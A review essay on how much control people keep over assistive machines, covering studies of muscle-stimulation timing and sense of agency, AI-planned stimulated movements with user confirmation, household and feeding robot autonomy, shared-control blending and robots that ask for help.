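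There is also a lot of room for improvement. In the third trial, participants took on average about six times as long as the 40 seconds that Koczy and colleagues give as the human baseline for the five tasks. Four people who practised longer and shared tips had an average best time of 58 seconds, though one of them had developed the system. Everyone in the main study had two working hands, so the results can't show how much the device would help someone with one or none.

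### Timing: when a stimulated movement feels like one's own

Electrical muscle stimulation moves the user's own limbs. Electrodes on the skin send pulses of current into a muscle, which contracts whether or not the user meant to move. Because the moving limb is her own and not a visibly separate robotic arm, she may be unsure whether she or the device moved it. Her impression depends heavily on timing.

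*Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) measured this with 12 people who had to tap a touchscreen as soon as a target appeared. In each trial, a pulse made the ring finger tap at a random time between 200 milliseconds before the target and 400 milliseconds after it. Participants then rated the tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

When the pulse came at almost the same moment as the target, people tapped far faster than anyone can react, and their average rating was 1.25. When the pulse came about 300 milliseconds later, the rating was 6.81, but they gained no time. The average was 5.13 for taps up to 80 milliseconds faster than a person's normal reaction, and 1.89 for taps 160 milliseconds faster.

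Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve to the ratings, rescaled so that 0 means no sense of agency and 1 means full agency:

$$A = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,k(P-t_0)}}, \qquad k = 0.017 \text{ per ms}, \quad t_0 = 77.6 \text{ ms}$$

P is the number of milliseconds gained. (The paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would wrongly make agency rise as the pulse gets earlier.) The curve gives 0.79 for no gain, 0.65 for 40 milliseconds, 0.49 for 80 and 0.20 for 160. Agency therefore falls gradually, rather than holding steady up to 80 milliseconds and then collapsing, and at 80 milliseconds it is about halfway down the scale. The average of 5.13 looks better because it includes many taps with smaller gains. The paper's subtitle, which ends "Without Compromising Agency", is too strong.

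They chose a speed-up of 80 milliseconds as a compromise. They assumed a normal reaction time of 280 milliseconds and a delay of 40 milliseconds between the pulse and the tap, so the pulse should come 280 − 80 − 40 = 160 milliseconds after the target appears. In a second experiment with 12 new people, pulses at that time produced a stronger sense of agency than pulses at the moment the target appeared.

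But those people reacted in 229 milliseconds on average during practice. By the same arithmetic, the pulse would have gained them only about 29 milliseconds, so a fixed delay doesn't suit everyone.

The second experiment also showed that good timing made people feel they had acted only if they intended to act. When participants relaxed and let the pulse move the finger at the same 160 milliseconds, their average rating was 1.1. In the other conditions they always intended to tap, because every target called for it. In most real tasks people can also choose not to move, and a stimulator with a preset delay can't detect that choice.

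Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Myo Action*, addressed this by using the person's own muscle activity as the trigger. A muscle's electrical activity starts tens of milliseconds before the finger presses on anything. Their device detects that activity and stimulates the same muscle, which then builds force faster than it would by itself. In a simple reaction test with 12 people, this cut the average time from 199 to 175 milliseconds.

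The same people then did a test in which a green light meant tap and a red light meant hold still, with equal numbers of each. Tanaka and colleagues compared their device with stimulation at a preset time, which they had calibrated for each person:

| Measure | Triggered by the muscle | Preset time |
|---|---|---|
| Agency on green, out of 7 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Agency on red, out of 7 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Correct responses | 89.2% | 50.4% |
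| Reaction time on green | 242 ms | 232 ms |

This is the fairest comparison for any of these devices, because the same people did the same task with the same stimulator. It clearly favours a device that follows the user's decision, although that version was about 10 milliseconds slower. But the preset version was bound to fail on red, since it fired every time and people could rarely resist it. A stimulator that could tell red from green would have avoided most of those errors, even with a preset delay. The experiment therefore shows that ignoring the user's decision is a bad idea, but it doesn't show that all preset rules are bad.

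Preserving that decision also limits how much faster a device can make a person. The muscle-triggered device saved about 23 milliseconds in the simple test, while another method cited in the paper, which primes the brain without moving the hand, saved only 8 milliseconds. Tanaka and colleagues also tested only a simple finger movement, and their device sometimes fired when the person meant to keep still.

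### An AI model that chooses the movement

In the tapping experiments, researchers chose the movement and varied only its timing. *Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an AI model chooses the movement. For example, a user can ask for help opening an unfamiliar German window. The system combines her request with a camera image, her location and her body position. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then infers how the window opens, converts this into a series of body movements and selects muscle stimulations to produce them.

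Ordinary code, with no AI model, then checks each stimulation against a table of joint limits. If the plan is to turn the wrist 45 degrees but it has only 14 degrees left, the code takes the other 31 from the elbow. The system tells the user what it is about to move and waits for her to confirm. During the movement, she can stop it by speaking or moving the other way.

GPT-4.1 has a lot of freedom to choose a movement that suits the situation, but the system always needs the user's permission before it stimulates anything, whether the task is opening a window or a pill bottle. Its autonomy is high for deciding and fixed at a low level for acting. A machine can therefore adapt to its surroundings without changing how much control the person has. The user can also reduce the stimulation to a nudge or a tingle, which is a form of adaptable control.

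Asking first is sensible because the plans are often imperfect. Ho and colleagues compared the system's instructions for 12 tasks with instructions handwritten by three of the researchers. On an error score where zero is a perfect match, the full system averaged 15.4, while GPT-4.1 given only a list of possible movements and the required format averaged 45.6. The system never matched the handwritten instructions perfectly, and instructions from the versions without joint limits sometimes included movements that a human body can't make. The system was also slow, taking 23.6 seconds on average to produce a plan.

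In a separate study, 12 people each tried six tasks, such as removing an avocado stone or opening a child-proof pill bottle. Ho and colleagues generated the instructions beforehand, and an experimenter triggered them. For five of the tasks, the first set of instructions contained a deliberate error, such as turning the person's neck instead of their hand. People still succeeded in 92% of trials. When the instructions were wrong, they usually asked the system for a correction, but in more than a quarter of cases they worked out the task without one.

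So people can often recognise a wrong movement once they feel it. The study doesn't show whether they would refuse it beforehand, because Ho and colleagues left out the spoken preview. With a dangerous tool, a user who notices a mistake only after her arm has moved may notice it too late. Using a mitre saw was one of the 12 tasks in the technical test, but it wasn't part of the study with people.

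### Consent and the right to override

In *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*, Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026) call a kill-switch for every system that moves someone's body a relatively easy first step. Their paper came out of a five-day workshop of 24 invited researchers and lists unsolved problems rather than experimental results.

Installing the switch may be easy, but deciding what it should do is harder. Cutting the current to a muscle immediately returns control of the limb to the wearer. But cutting power to the arm that is stirring the fondue might leave it in the hot pot or drop it on the floor, and opening the KTH hand would drop the drill. The safe response depends on what the device is doing, so even if the wearer always has the right to stop it, what the switch does may need to vary.

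Some stimulated movements are also too fast to override reliably. A user can push back against one that lasts several seconds, as Ho and colleagues intend, but Tanaka's participants could rarely resist a 40-millisecond pulse. People need to be able to refuse such fast stimulation in advance, and Tanaka and colleagues included a touch button that turns the muscle trigger off. Mueller and colleagues want control to pass smoothly between person and machine in normal use and return to the person immediately in an emergency. They add that people must be able to discover that they can take back control.

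Consent is difficult even when the controls work, because other people may pressure the user. Mueller and colleagues discuss a device that lifts a worker's hands off the keyboard to enforce breaks. An employer facing a deadline could lengthen the time between breaks, or the worker might feel obliged to turn the device off.

The mechanic could face the same problem if her garage expected her to keep her extra arm in its fastest mode. Adaptable control protects people only if they are free to use it, which is a good argument for setting some limits that neither the wearer nor her employer can change. The workshop paper doesn't make this argument.

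Mueller and colleagues also suggest measuring how much control a user feels in real time, so that the device can adjust its behaviour. But in the tapping experiments, one of Kasahara's participants gave the top rating to taps in which they hadn't noticed the stimulator, even though it had often moved the finger before they could. A device that adjusted itself to maximise the feeling of control could learn to time its pulses well without giving the user any more real control. If such a device injured someone, a reliable log of its pulses would be better evidence than the user's memory for deciding whether the user or the device caused the movement.

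## Household and feeding robots: how much control people want as tasks and risks change

A robot that waters plants rarely touches its owner, so its distance from the owner's body matters less than it does for a wearable robotic arm. The danger depends more on the task. Overwatering a fern is a nuisance, but giving the wrong snack to a child with allergies could be fatal.

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people how much control they would want over a household robot in different situations. The study described four versions of the same one-armed, wheeled robot, and participants rated the sense of agency they would have with each. Each rating averaged the answers to six questions, on a five-point scale, about topics such as control, predictability and responsibility.

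Yang and colleagues then fitted a model to the ratings:

$$\text{agency} = 3.365 - 0.865A - 1.996T + 0.980AT + 1.250R$$

A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and T is 1 if a third party programs or operates it. R is 1 if the participant trusts that third party. Leaving trust aside, the model gives these results:

| Robot | How it works | Change in agency | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-controlled | The user steers it remotely | 0 | 3.37 |
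| User-programmed | The user shows it a task, and it then works alone | −0.87 | 2.50 |
| Fully autonomous | It follows the manufacturer's program | −0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 = −1.88 | 1.48 |
| Stranger-operated | A hired professional steers it remotely | −2.00 | 1.37 |

Users' sense of agency fell more than twice as much when a stranger controlled the robot as when the robot carried out a task the user had taught it. So users can feel more in control when a robot acts alone than when another person steers it. Yang and colleagues conclude that who programs or operates the robot matters more than whether it acts alone.

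The evidence for this is weaker when the third party is a manufacturer. Of the two autonomous robots, the one programmed by the manufacturer scores 1.02 points lower than the one programmed by the user. That gap is only slightly larger than the 0.87-point drop from letting the robot act alone. When a third party is in charge, autonomy makes almost no difference.

The positive interaction term (+0.980) may be partly due to the rating scale, which can't go below 1. Without the term, the model would predict a rating of 0.50 for the fully autonomous robot. A second drawback can't lower a rating much further if it is already near the bottom of the scale.

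The descriptions of the two autonomous robots differed in other ways. Participants read that they could take over the user-programmed robot with a controller if they disliked what it did, and that the fully autonomous robot might start chores without being asked. In the simulated spoon-feeding experiment described earlier, being able to stop the arm accounted for most of the increase in trust. Some of the agency that Yang and colleagues attribute to programming may likewise come from being able to take over.

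### How risk changed people's choices

Participants then ranked the four robots for eight household scenarios. Yang and colleagues dropped two scenarios that participants had found confusing or interpreted differently, and analysed the other six.

For watering plants and fetching the mail, people liked the fully autonomous and user-programmed robots best. Over 90% of those who stressed the low risk ranked one of these two first. More than a third of participants had security or trust concerns, for example about a stranger seeing their parcels and address.

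The user-controlled robot was the most common first choice for feeding the dog and playing a board game with an ill mother. People disagreed about second place, and 43% preferred the user-programmed robot to the stranger-operated one. Their reasons concerned relationships as much as danger. One participant compared the remote operator to a pet sitter, and another thought the mother would feel less lonely if a person controlled the robot.

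The last two scenarios were preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching the user's own medication after surgery. People overwhelmingly ranked the user-controlled robot first and the fully autonomous one last for both tasks. Half mentioned the high risk and wanting more agency, and one wrote "I only trust myself here".

The fully autonomous robot went from joint favourite to last choice when a mistake could harm someone's health, which is direct evidence that the same people want different levels of autonomy for different tasks. They also wanted to be more involved when a robot was helping them than when a person was.

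But nobody in the study used a robot. A few participants ranked the user-controlled version lower because they doubted they could steer it well, and the others may have overestimated their skill. Someone recovering from surgery and steering a robot arm using a camera view could easily pick up the wrong bottle. The fact that people want control over risky tasks doesn't show that their control would make those tasks safer.

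Yang and colleagues also used a narrow sample of 21 participants recruited at one American university, 18 of them women. Every participant was between 18 and 34, but many of the people who would depend on such a robot are much older.

### Better performance with less feeling of control

People's sense of agency can also fall when they use a real robot. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people steer a robot arm towards objects with a joystick. A computer that had already been given the target blended its direction with theirs, using the same α as in the first section, where 0 is all human and 1 is all machine.

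Suppose a user pushes the joystick straight ahead, but the direct path to a can is 60 degrees to her left. If her command and the robot's have the same speed, the arm heads 30 degrees to the left when α is 0.5, about 46 degrees when it is 0.75, and directly towards the can when it is 1. Even when α is 1, the joystick sets the speed and the arm stops if she lets go.

Participants tried five values of α without knowing which was active. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths, but participants reported feeling less in control of it. Across all these trials, the correlation between participants' sense of control and the arm's path length was 0.52.

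This is a cleaner comparison than the survey, because people did the same task with the same arm and only α changed. However, path length favours the computer, which always aimed straight at a target it already knew, so the result doesn't show that more help would make people more successful when the computer had to guess what they wanted. In some trials with high α, the path was nearly direct and the agency score was still above the midpoint, so better performance doesn't always make people feel they have lost control.

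Collier and colleagues warn that people with disabilities may experience agency differently. They cite an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive robot for three weeks. Full autonomy took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

Manual control is less appealing when the controls work badly. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, 30 healthy adults worked in pairs to fetch food and drink with two robots in a simulated kitchen. They used the three levels described earlier, from steering by gaze to simply choosing a meal and a drink. The task failed if a robot delivered the wrong item or if the pair took more than ten minutes, so the number of wrong deliveries follows from the other results:

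| Level | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Wrong item | Average time | Time spent giving commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted teleoperation | 2 of 15 | 10 | 3 | 483 s | 250 s |
| Shared autonomy | 12 of 15 | 1 | 2 | 425 s | 143 s |
| Full automation | 10 of 15 | 0 | 5 | 151 s | 17 s |

Participants generally preferred full automation, which they found easiest to use and least tiring. They may have felt slightly less agency with it than with shared autonomy, but no two levels differed significantly.

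This seems to contradict the joystick experiment, but the quality of the controls may explain the difference. The system used brain signals to tell which of two options a person wanted, and in tests it was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People are unlikely to feel in control if the robot often misreads their commands, even if they nominally make every decision.

The levels also used different input devices. At the middle level, people selected an object by looking at it and used brain signals only to choose the action. Under full automation, they had to choose the food with brain signals. The difference between 12 and 10 successes was not significant and might have disappeared if people had selected by gaze at both levels.

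Still, all five failures under full automation were wrong deliveries, the kind of error a parent would fear when a robot prepares food for a child with allergies. Participants in the simulation lost nothing when a robot brought wine instead of water, so they were free to prefer the fastest system.

### Feeding robots and control during a meal

Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, had ten people with mobility impairments test a robot arm that speared pieces of fruit and brought them to the user's mouth. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose between two ways of spearing the fruit, told the robot when to approach and chose between two angles for the fork. In each partially autonomous version, the robot made one of these three decisions.

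Participants had no clear preference for partial autonomy over low autonomy. Another eight people, who watched videos of the robot online, may have preferred the least autonomy when automation errors were frequent, but no difference was statistically significant. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate preference in either direction. Still, it gives designers a reason not to assume that users want every decision automated.

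In a separate part of the study, the robot was always fully autonomous, and people ate either alone or with their caregiver. They preferred to give commands by voice when alone, but rated a web interface more highly in company. Every voice command had to start by addressing Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and doing so would interrupt a conversation. The study didn't test whether company also changed how much autonomy people wanted the robot to have.

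Posture can matter too. Karim, Nanavati and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Levels of Autonomy for Personalization in Assistive Robotics*, interviewed a man with quadriplegia who often sits at an angle to the table or parallel to it, for instance in restaurants, which makes it hard for the robot to find the plate. He watched simulated videos of three solutions: steering the arm to the plate himself, steering it until the camera saw part of the plate and letting the robot do the rest, or leaving the whole search to the robot.

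He said he would share the search 99% of the time, but he suggested a button to tell the robot when to take over. If the robot took more than 30 seconds, he would rather find the plate himself. The button would be a form of adaptable control, though this is only one person's reaction to videos.

By 2025, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues had tested a feeding robot with this kind of control at real meals, as they describe in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*. Six people used it in a cafeteria, offices and a conference room, and in a second study one man used it at home for ten meals over five days. The user taps a piece of food in the camera image, and the robot spears it and brings it to their mouth. At any point, the user can pause the robot, send it back a step or redirect it.

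Nanavati and colleagues gave users this control because so much can go wrong during a meal. The user may cough or get drawn into a conversation, the food may fall off the fork, or the robot may stop too far from their face. One of the two people with quadriplegia who helped design the system pointed out that users could fix many of these problems themselves if they had enough control.

Engineers fixed other limits in advance. The arm stops if it meets more than 1 newton of force, roughly the weight of a small apple, while approaching the face. During most other movements, the limit is 4 newtons. So the user can change the robot's level of autonomy, while its safety limit varies according to a preset table.

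The robot fed people for more than 15 hours in total. Most users rated its usability average or better and thought it gave them more independence and control than a caregiver does. This shows that adaptable control can work at real meals, but the study didn't compare it with a fixed level of autonomy. The man who used the robot at home had helped develop it and co-authored the paper.

Nanavati and colleagues suggest that several commercial feeding robots may have disappeared from the market because they relied on fixed motions, which dropped food or strained users' necks. This is a reason to avoid fixed motions, but a robot can vary its motions while keeping a fixed level of autonomy. For example, it can adjust its fork to each piece of food and still ask permission before every bite.

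Users may also be able to change a robot's rules in everyday language. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes FEAST, a feeding system in which the user says or types a preference and a language model turns it into changes to the robot's behaviour tree, a chart of the steps the robot follows. Its developers consulted 21 people with disabilities, and two community researchers tried the system over five days at home. According to the paper, building one system that works in social settings and can be customised for each user remains an open challenge.

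### When a task needs more than the robot can do

Robots may also need to change their level of autonomy because they lack the knowledge or the reach to finish a task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Language Environment*, had 52 people clean a virtual apartment in groups of four. In each group, one person played the human, two played robots with arms and one played a robot vacuum cleaner. Liu and colleagues then classified how independently each robot had worked on each task. These are some of the results for the robots with arms:

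| Task | Alone | With some help | Directed by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put toys away | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Put dirty dishes in the sink | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Throw out rubbish | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Put clean dishes on a high shelf | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Spray and wipe tables | 11 | 6 | 6 |

The robots mostly put toys away by themselves, but sometimes had to ask whether an object was rubbish. They couldn't reach the high shelf, so they needed the human's help there. When two robots cleaned a table together, one often directed the other.

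A robot that never asked for help would have failed at the shelf, whatever its owner preferred. But a single rule, such as "work alone until you lack information or reach, then ask", would produce much of the variation in the table without any sophisticated judgement about autonomy. The rule could still be difficult for a real robot to follow, because the robot has to recognise what it doesn't know. In the study, people played the robots and could recognise when they were unsure.

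In interviews, participants wanted robots to handle routine chores alone and ask about unfamiliar ones. Many also wanted robots to start with little autonomy and gain more as they learned the user's habits. Most said they would prefer to lead the work, but during the study's game the robots led an average of 5.3 coordinating conversations per session and the human led 4.2.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as people giving up control once they trust a robot. That is possible, but 39 of the 52 participants had played robots, so most of those who said they wanted to lead had no chance to do so as the human. The human players also knew that people controlled the robots, which may have made them more willing to hand over work.

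### How strong the evidence is

The broader research doesn't settle how much control people want. In their review, Glawe and colleagues grouped 22 studies by what the researchers had varied, such as how a robot communicates or how much it adapts to the user, and found no clear trend in any group.

Five of the studies looked at robots that adapted to their users, with mixed results. Children playing an educational game about diabetes felt more autonomous with a robot that offered choices and acknowledged their mood. But a tutoring robot that explained wrong answers made no clear difference, and neither did a highly interactive robot for adult learners. In another study, offering choices alone had no noticeable effect.

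These studies measured whether people felt they were acting by their own choice, and none tested how a robot's adaptation affected the sense of agency. A robot can also adapt its explanations or encouragement without changing its level of autonomy, so the results apply only indirectly to the robots discussed here.

The review covers work up to early 2024, so it doesn't include most of the studies in this section. It would have excluded Collier's arm anyway because a person has to operate it. Glawe and colleagues didn't formally assess the studies' quality and considered the methods too different to combine in a meta-analysis. Most of the studies they found used short laboratory tasks, which can't show whether people would want the same amount of control after living with a robot for a year.

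### Should the robot change its own level of autonomy?

People's preferences vary with the task, but it doesn't follow that a robot should decide for itself when to change its level of autonomy. The participants in Yang's survey could get what they wanted by choosing a setting for each chore, such as letting the robot water the plants alone but steering it themselves when it fetched medicine.

The robot's autonomy would still depend on context, since its level would change from one chore to the next. But the robot would only have to look up the user's choice, and the level would stay the same until the chore was finished. Six chores would need six settings, which are much easier to check than a program that estimates risk.

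The joystick experiment somewhat supports this idea. In a second part, Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial for changing α whenever they liked. Participants didn't change the setting during the task in two-thirds of 192 trials, and they changed it enough for people to notice the difference in only 15.6%. Nearly everyone who changed it did so only once.

But the dial started at 0.5 in every trial, and the average setting stayed close to that in 54% of them. Turning the dial while steering takes attention, so people may have kept the default to avoid the trouble of changing it. At home, the company that chooses the default could end up deciding how much autonomy many users' robots have.

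People may also want to vary things other than autonomy. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) studies how to learn what people with paralysis want from a robot that helps prepare meals. It covered the robot's speed, how often it notifies the user and how close it comes. A robot can change all three without making more decisions by itself.

None of these studies compares a robot that changes its own level of autonomy with one whose user chooses a level for each task. Yang and colleagues leave the study of robots that vary their own autonomy to future research. In the office game described earlier, an agent that adjusted its autonomy had an advantage over fixed levels, but it was not compared with levels that players had chosen for each task.

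Setting the robot's autonomy separately for each task would work poorly when risks change unexpectedly. Making a snack becomes more dangerous when a child with a nut allergy visits, and the user may forget to change the setting. A meal can become dangerous within seconds if the user starts coughing. Nanavati's robot lets the user pause it, but someone who is choking may be unable to speak or press a button.

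In that case the robot should be able to stop without waiting for a command. A sensible compromise would be to let the robot reduce its own autonomy but require the user's permission to increase it. If the robot mistook a laugh for a cough, it would only delay the next bite, as long as it moved the fork away from the user's mouth before stopping.

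## Assistance that follows the user's signals

A feeding robot can stop when its user coughs, even though she didn't mean the cough as a signal. Robots can also respond to cues such as a glance or a rise in heart rate, but much of the research starts from a deliberate signal, the push on a joystick. In the joystick experiment by Collier and colleagues, the computer was told in advance which object the user wanted. At home, it would have to infer the object from her movements and then set how much of the steering to take over.

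### From a push to a share of control

Suppose a user is steering a robot arm across a table with a cup on the left and a phone on the right. The robot starts by giving each object a probability of 0.5. It repeatedly compares her push with the movement that would reach each object, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid \text{push}) \propto P(\text{push} \mid g)\,P(g)$$

g is a possible goal, P(g) is its probability before the push, and P(push | g) is how likely the user would be to push that way if she wanted g. If her hand slips to the right, and such a push is four times as likely from someone who wants the phone, the odds become 4 to 1, so the phone's probability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

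The robot then blends the two commands, adding a share α of its own to a share 1 − α of hers. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa set out this method in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). Collier and Admoni point out in *Uncovering People’s Preferences for Robot Autonomy in Assistive Teleoperation* that many systems raise α as the robot becomes more confident about the goal.

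In the simplest version, α equals the confidence, 0.8. But the user wants the cup, so she now pushes left at 0.10 metres per second while the robot heads right at the same speed. Counting right as positive, the arm's velocity is 0.2 × (−0.10) + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.06 metres per second, so it moves right, away from the cup.

Her push to the left is also new evidence. If it favours the cup by 4 to 1, the odds return to even, α drops to 0.5 and the two commands cancel out. After another such update, both commands point left. The mistake may last only a moment, but it lasts longer if the robot has already assigned a high probability to the wrong object. Three slips to the right would make the odds 64 to 1, and the robot would then need three updates in the other direction just to stop the arm.

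The exact definition of confidence matters a lot. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, use the gap in probability between the two most likely goals, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. They also weight the robot's commands for all the goals by probability, so its own command would be 0.06 to the right instead of 0.10. If α equalled the gap, the arm would almost stop, moving left at 0.004 metres per second, instead of going the wrong way as the other robot does on the same evidence.

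Both measures compare only the goals on the robot's list. If the user is reaching for a light switch that isn't on the list, the phone can still look much more likely than the cup. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) warns that the robot may then help with the wrong goal, and proposes setting the robot's share of control from a separate estimate of confidence in the most likely goal.

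The robot can also update its list of possible targets as they appear or move. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, did this with a camera on the arm. In a study with 18 people, this worked about as well as giving the robot the correct locations in advance, and took less effort than steering without help. When the locations given in advance were wrong or incomplete, most people preferred the camera.

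Blending can be unsafe even when the robot's guess is correct. If a vase is straight ahead, the user may steer left around it while the robot steers right, and averaging the two commands sends the robot into the vase. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) argues that any linear blending can turn two safe commands into a collision, and that it is hard to predict when.

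Chen and colleagues compared blending with unassisted steering. Twelve people, nine of them with a background in robotics, used a robot arm to pick up stationery. Blending saved time, but when people went back and forth between objects, their commands matched the robot's less than they did without help.

A third version made the arm easier to move in the direction the robot predicted and, when the robot's confidence was high, pulled it that way. People worked faster with this version, their commands agreed more with the robot's, and 10 of the 12 preferred it. The higher agreement is hard to interpret, because the robot may have predicted people's intentions better or people may have given in to the pull. Participants also changed targets on a sound cue, which makes the changes more clear-cut than when someone is really undecided.

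### What the usual safeguards cost

Belsare and colleagues cap the robot's share, α, at 0.8 so that the user always has some control, but in the cup example she would have little. If she let go of the joystick, the arm would move right at 0.08 metres per second, and pushing fully left would only slow it to 0.06. If her command and the robot's have the same speed, she can be sure of stopping the arm only when the cap is 0.5 or lower.

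Their system relies on more than the cap, since its confidence also falls when she disagrees:

$$c = 0.3\,(u_{human} \cdot u_{robot}) + 0.7\,e^{-d}$$

The first term measures how well the user's command, u_human, agrees with the robot's, u_robot, and d is the distance to the object. When the arm is almost touching an object, c is about 1.0 if she pushes straight towards it and 0.4 if she pushes straight away. A lower cap would protect her more but weaken the help when the robot's guess is right. With α capped at 0.5, at least half of any tremor in her hand reaches the arm, compared with a fifth when α is 0.8.

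Another safeguard is a confidence threshold, below which the robot doesn't help at all. With a threshold of 0.9, one slip to the right would leave the user in full control. Two slips would raise the probability that the user wants the phone to 16/17, or 0.94, and the robot would start helping. This prevents some early mistakes, but someone who finds the joystick tiring has to start every movement without help.

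*BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for correcting a robot while it learns, gives the person more control when they disagree with the robot, when they push hard or when the robot is uncertain. Pushing hard is a natural way to object, but many users of assistive arms have weak muscles, and others have spasms that the robot could mistake for an objection. The method also shifts control gradually so that the person can adjust, which delays the return of control.

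None of these safeguards depends on how much help the user wants. Collier and Admoni cite an earlier study in which people could customise the rule for sharing control but didn't choose the one that gave the best performance, even after trying it.

The robot can also ask whether the user wants the cup. One question resolves the doubt, but asking before every movement would be slower than steering. It would help if the robot could infer the answer from what the user is already doing.

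### Cues that users don't mean to send

*Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) analyses comments from people who had tried two feeding robots that respond to the user's signals. WAFFLE uses glasses with a motion sensor and a contact microphone to detect chewing, speech and head movements, and brings the next bite when the user seems ready. CRAFTT monitors the user's face, head and gaze for signs of discomfort, and adjusts how fast the fork approaches and how close it comes.

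Seventeen people, two of them with motor impairments, compared WAFFLE with a robot that waited for them to open their mouth and one that used a timer. All seven relevant comments described WAFFLE as less work, but people reported a similar reduction with the timer, so the reduction seems to come from not having to signal for each bite. People felt more in control with WAFFLE than with the timer because WAFFLE waited while they chewed or talked.

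The benefit disappeared when the sensors misread the user. One participant had to watch the robot because it sometimes failed to detect that they were still chewing, and some felt they had to sit unnaturally still. A few preferred opening their mouth, which gave them a clear way to tell the robot to bring the fork.

CRAFTT's 26 participants, none of whom had motor impairments, didn't know which version of the robot was adapting to them. Of the 15 relevant comments, 13 described feeling in control when the robot responded to the participant. One participant liked the adaptive version because it moved faster, and another because it moved slower. Others preferred the version that didn't adapt because it was more consistent.

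These comments are useful evidence of what people notice, but weak evidence of how common each reaction is. The counts cover only the people who mentioned a topic, one person coded the comments for each robot, and some of the researchers had helped build the robots. CRAFTT's participants answered one open question, about which version they would choose and why, which encourages praise for whichever version they liked.

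Emotions are harder to detect than chewing. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people each controlled two robot arms remotely to handle blocks and test tubes. Ten had no help, ten had help triggered by the geometry of the task, and ten had help triggered when facial video, heart signals and arm movements suggested stress, frustration, tiredness or sadness for a full second. The help took over one arm and moved it to the target while the person kept control of the other, rather than blending the person's commands with the robot's.

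| Average for each group | No help | Triggered by geometry | Triggered by emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, first task (0–10) | 4.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Mental workload, second task (0–10) | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Feeling of overall control (0–10) | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Reported states that were negative | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Share of the second task completed | 53% | 57% | 40% |

On the first task, the people without help reported the lowest workload. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of getting used to a machine that intervenes. People concentrated so hard on the camera view that they missed the on-screen messages announcing help, and they sometimes fought the arm for control.

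The group with emotion-triggered help felt most in control but completed the least of the second task, putting test tubes in a rack. Each person tried only one version and each group had ten people, so these differences could easily reflect who was in which group.

It is also doubtful that the system recognised people's emotions, since it matched their own descriptions only 25.9% of the time. People in that group described themselves as focused or happy in 79% of their reports, so a program that always answered "focused" might have done better. The trigger only had to separate negative states from the rest, which may be easier, but some people looked tense when concentrating well and others smiled when confused.

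A pilot of StretchBot, an exercise coach described by Vogelgesang, Soltani and colleagues (2026), suggests that adaptation may reduce trust. The three participants rated their trust in the scripted version at an average of 3.33 out of 5 and in the adaptive version at 2.67, a difference of only two points when all three participants' ratings are added together.

### Robots that ask when they are unsure

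A robot that can't read its user reliably could act only when it is sure and otherwise ask, but AI models are often confident and wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a list of options with a known chance of including the right one.

The KnowNo system uses a language model to suggest four possible next steps. It adds "an option not listed here" and has the model score all five. To find out how far to trust the scores, engineers collect scenarios with known answers. For each one, they calculate 1 minus the score of the right option, so a high number means the model did badly.

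Suppose they have 99 scenarios and want the robot to succeed 85% of the time. They sort the 99 numbers and take the 85th smallest, say 0.70. The robot then keeps every option with a score of at least 0.30. It acts if exactly one option remains and otherwise asks.

For example, someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the scores are 0.50 for plastic and 0.35 for metal, the robot asks which bowl to use. If plastic scores 0.80, it puts that bowl in without asking.

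The method works even if the model's scores are poor. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its number is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking. So there is at least an 85% chance that it is among the lowest 85, in which case the right option is on the list. A worse model leads to longer lists and more questions, but not to more mistakes. KnowNo asked for help 86% of the time with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2.

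Ren and colleagues tested the PaLM 2 version on a robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but finished the task in only 76%, because the guarantee covers choosing the right step, not carrying it out. Without help, it finished the task in 51% of trials. In a longer task, sorting toy food, it reached 74% against a target of 75%, but it asked for help in 92% of trials.

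The guarantee also holds only if the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and the person answers correctly. If the robot interrupts someone in most tasks, that person may start agreeing to whatever it suggests, and then the guarantee fails.

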